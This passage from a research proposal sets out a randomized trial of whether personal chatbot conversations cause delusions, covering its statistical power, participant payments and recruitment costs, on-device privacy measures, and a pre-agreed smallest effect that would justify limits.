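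2.8 × √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 15,000) ≈ 0.45 percentage points

If only 70% of the first group stopped, the effect on those who did would have to be about 0.65 points (0.45 ÷ 0.7) for the trial to detect it. The trial could therefore detect the harm if chatbots caused about a third of the delusions, but it would miss a much rarer harm. To detect one extra case per 10,000 users, each group would need about 63 million people. Only a developer could run a comparison of that size, and an outside body would have to control who was assigned to each group and the health data.

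Payments to participants would probably be the largest expense. Paying 30,000 people $150 each would cost $4.5 million, and if a tenth of them needed a $300 interview, that would add $900,000. Recruitment could also be expensive, because if one person in five is eligible and a quarter of those agree, the office has to contact 600,000 people. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) paid 36 students $10 each for their ChatGPT histories, which was enough to describe how they used it but not to measure a rare harm. A public body should commit the whole sum in advance, so that nobody can end the trial because of its early results.

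**Privacy.** The researchers need to know whether people really stopped, but not what they wrote. A program on each participant's own device could count the personal conversations in the exported history and send only the count and the model's name. The software in *The Rise of AI Companions* also processed chats on the user's device, and it let people remove sensitive passages before sharing the rest. Removing names from full transcripts would protect people less, because the content can still reveal a great deal, a risk that *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines. The student study kept no link between a history and its donor, which is safer but prevents follow-up research of the kind later done on the St. Louis teeth. In this trial, the statistics office would hold the only key linking records to participants and use it for follow-up studies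 to which they had agreed.

Before the trial starts, a panel that includes no developers sets the smallest effect that would justify limiting such conversations. It might choose 0.65 percentage points, or between six and seven extra people in every 1,000, which most newspaper readers could understand. If chatbots made no difference, the trial would have about an 80% chance of ruling out an effect that large. If it did rule one out, campaigners would have to accept that the evidence did not support a general limit for adults of this age, though the finding would not cover teenagers or later models. The case for a limit would be weaker still if the people who stopped became lonelier or more depressed than those who carried on.
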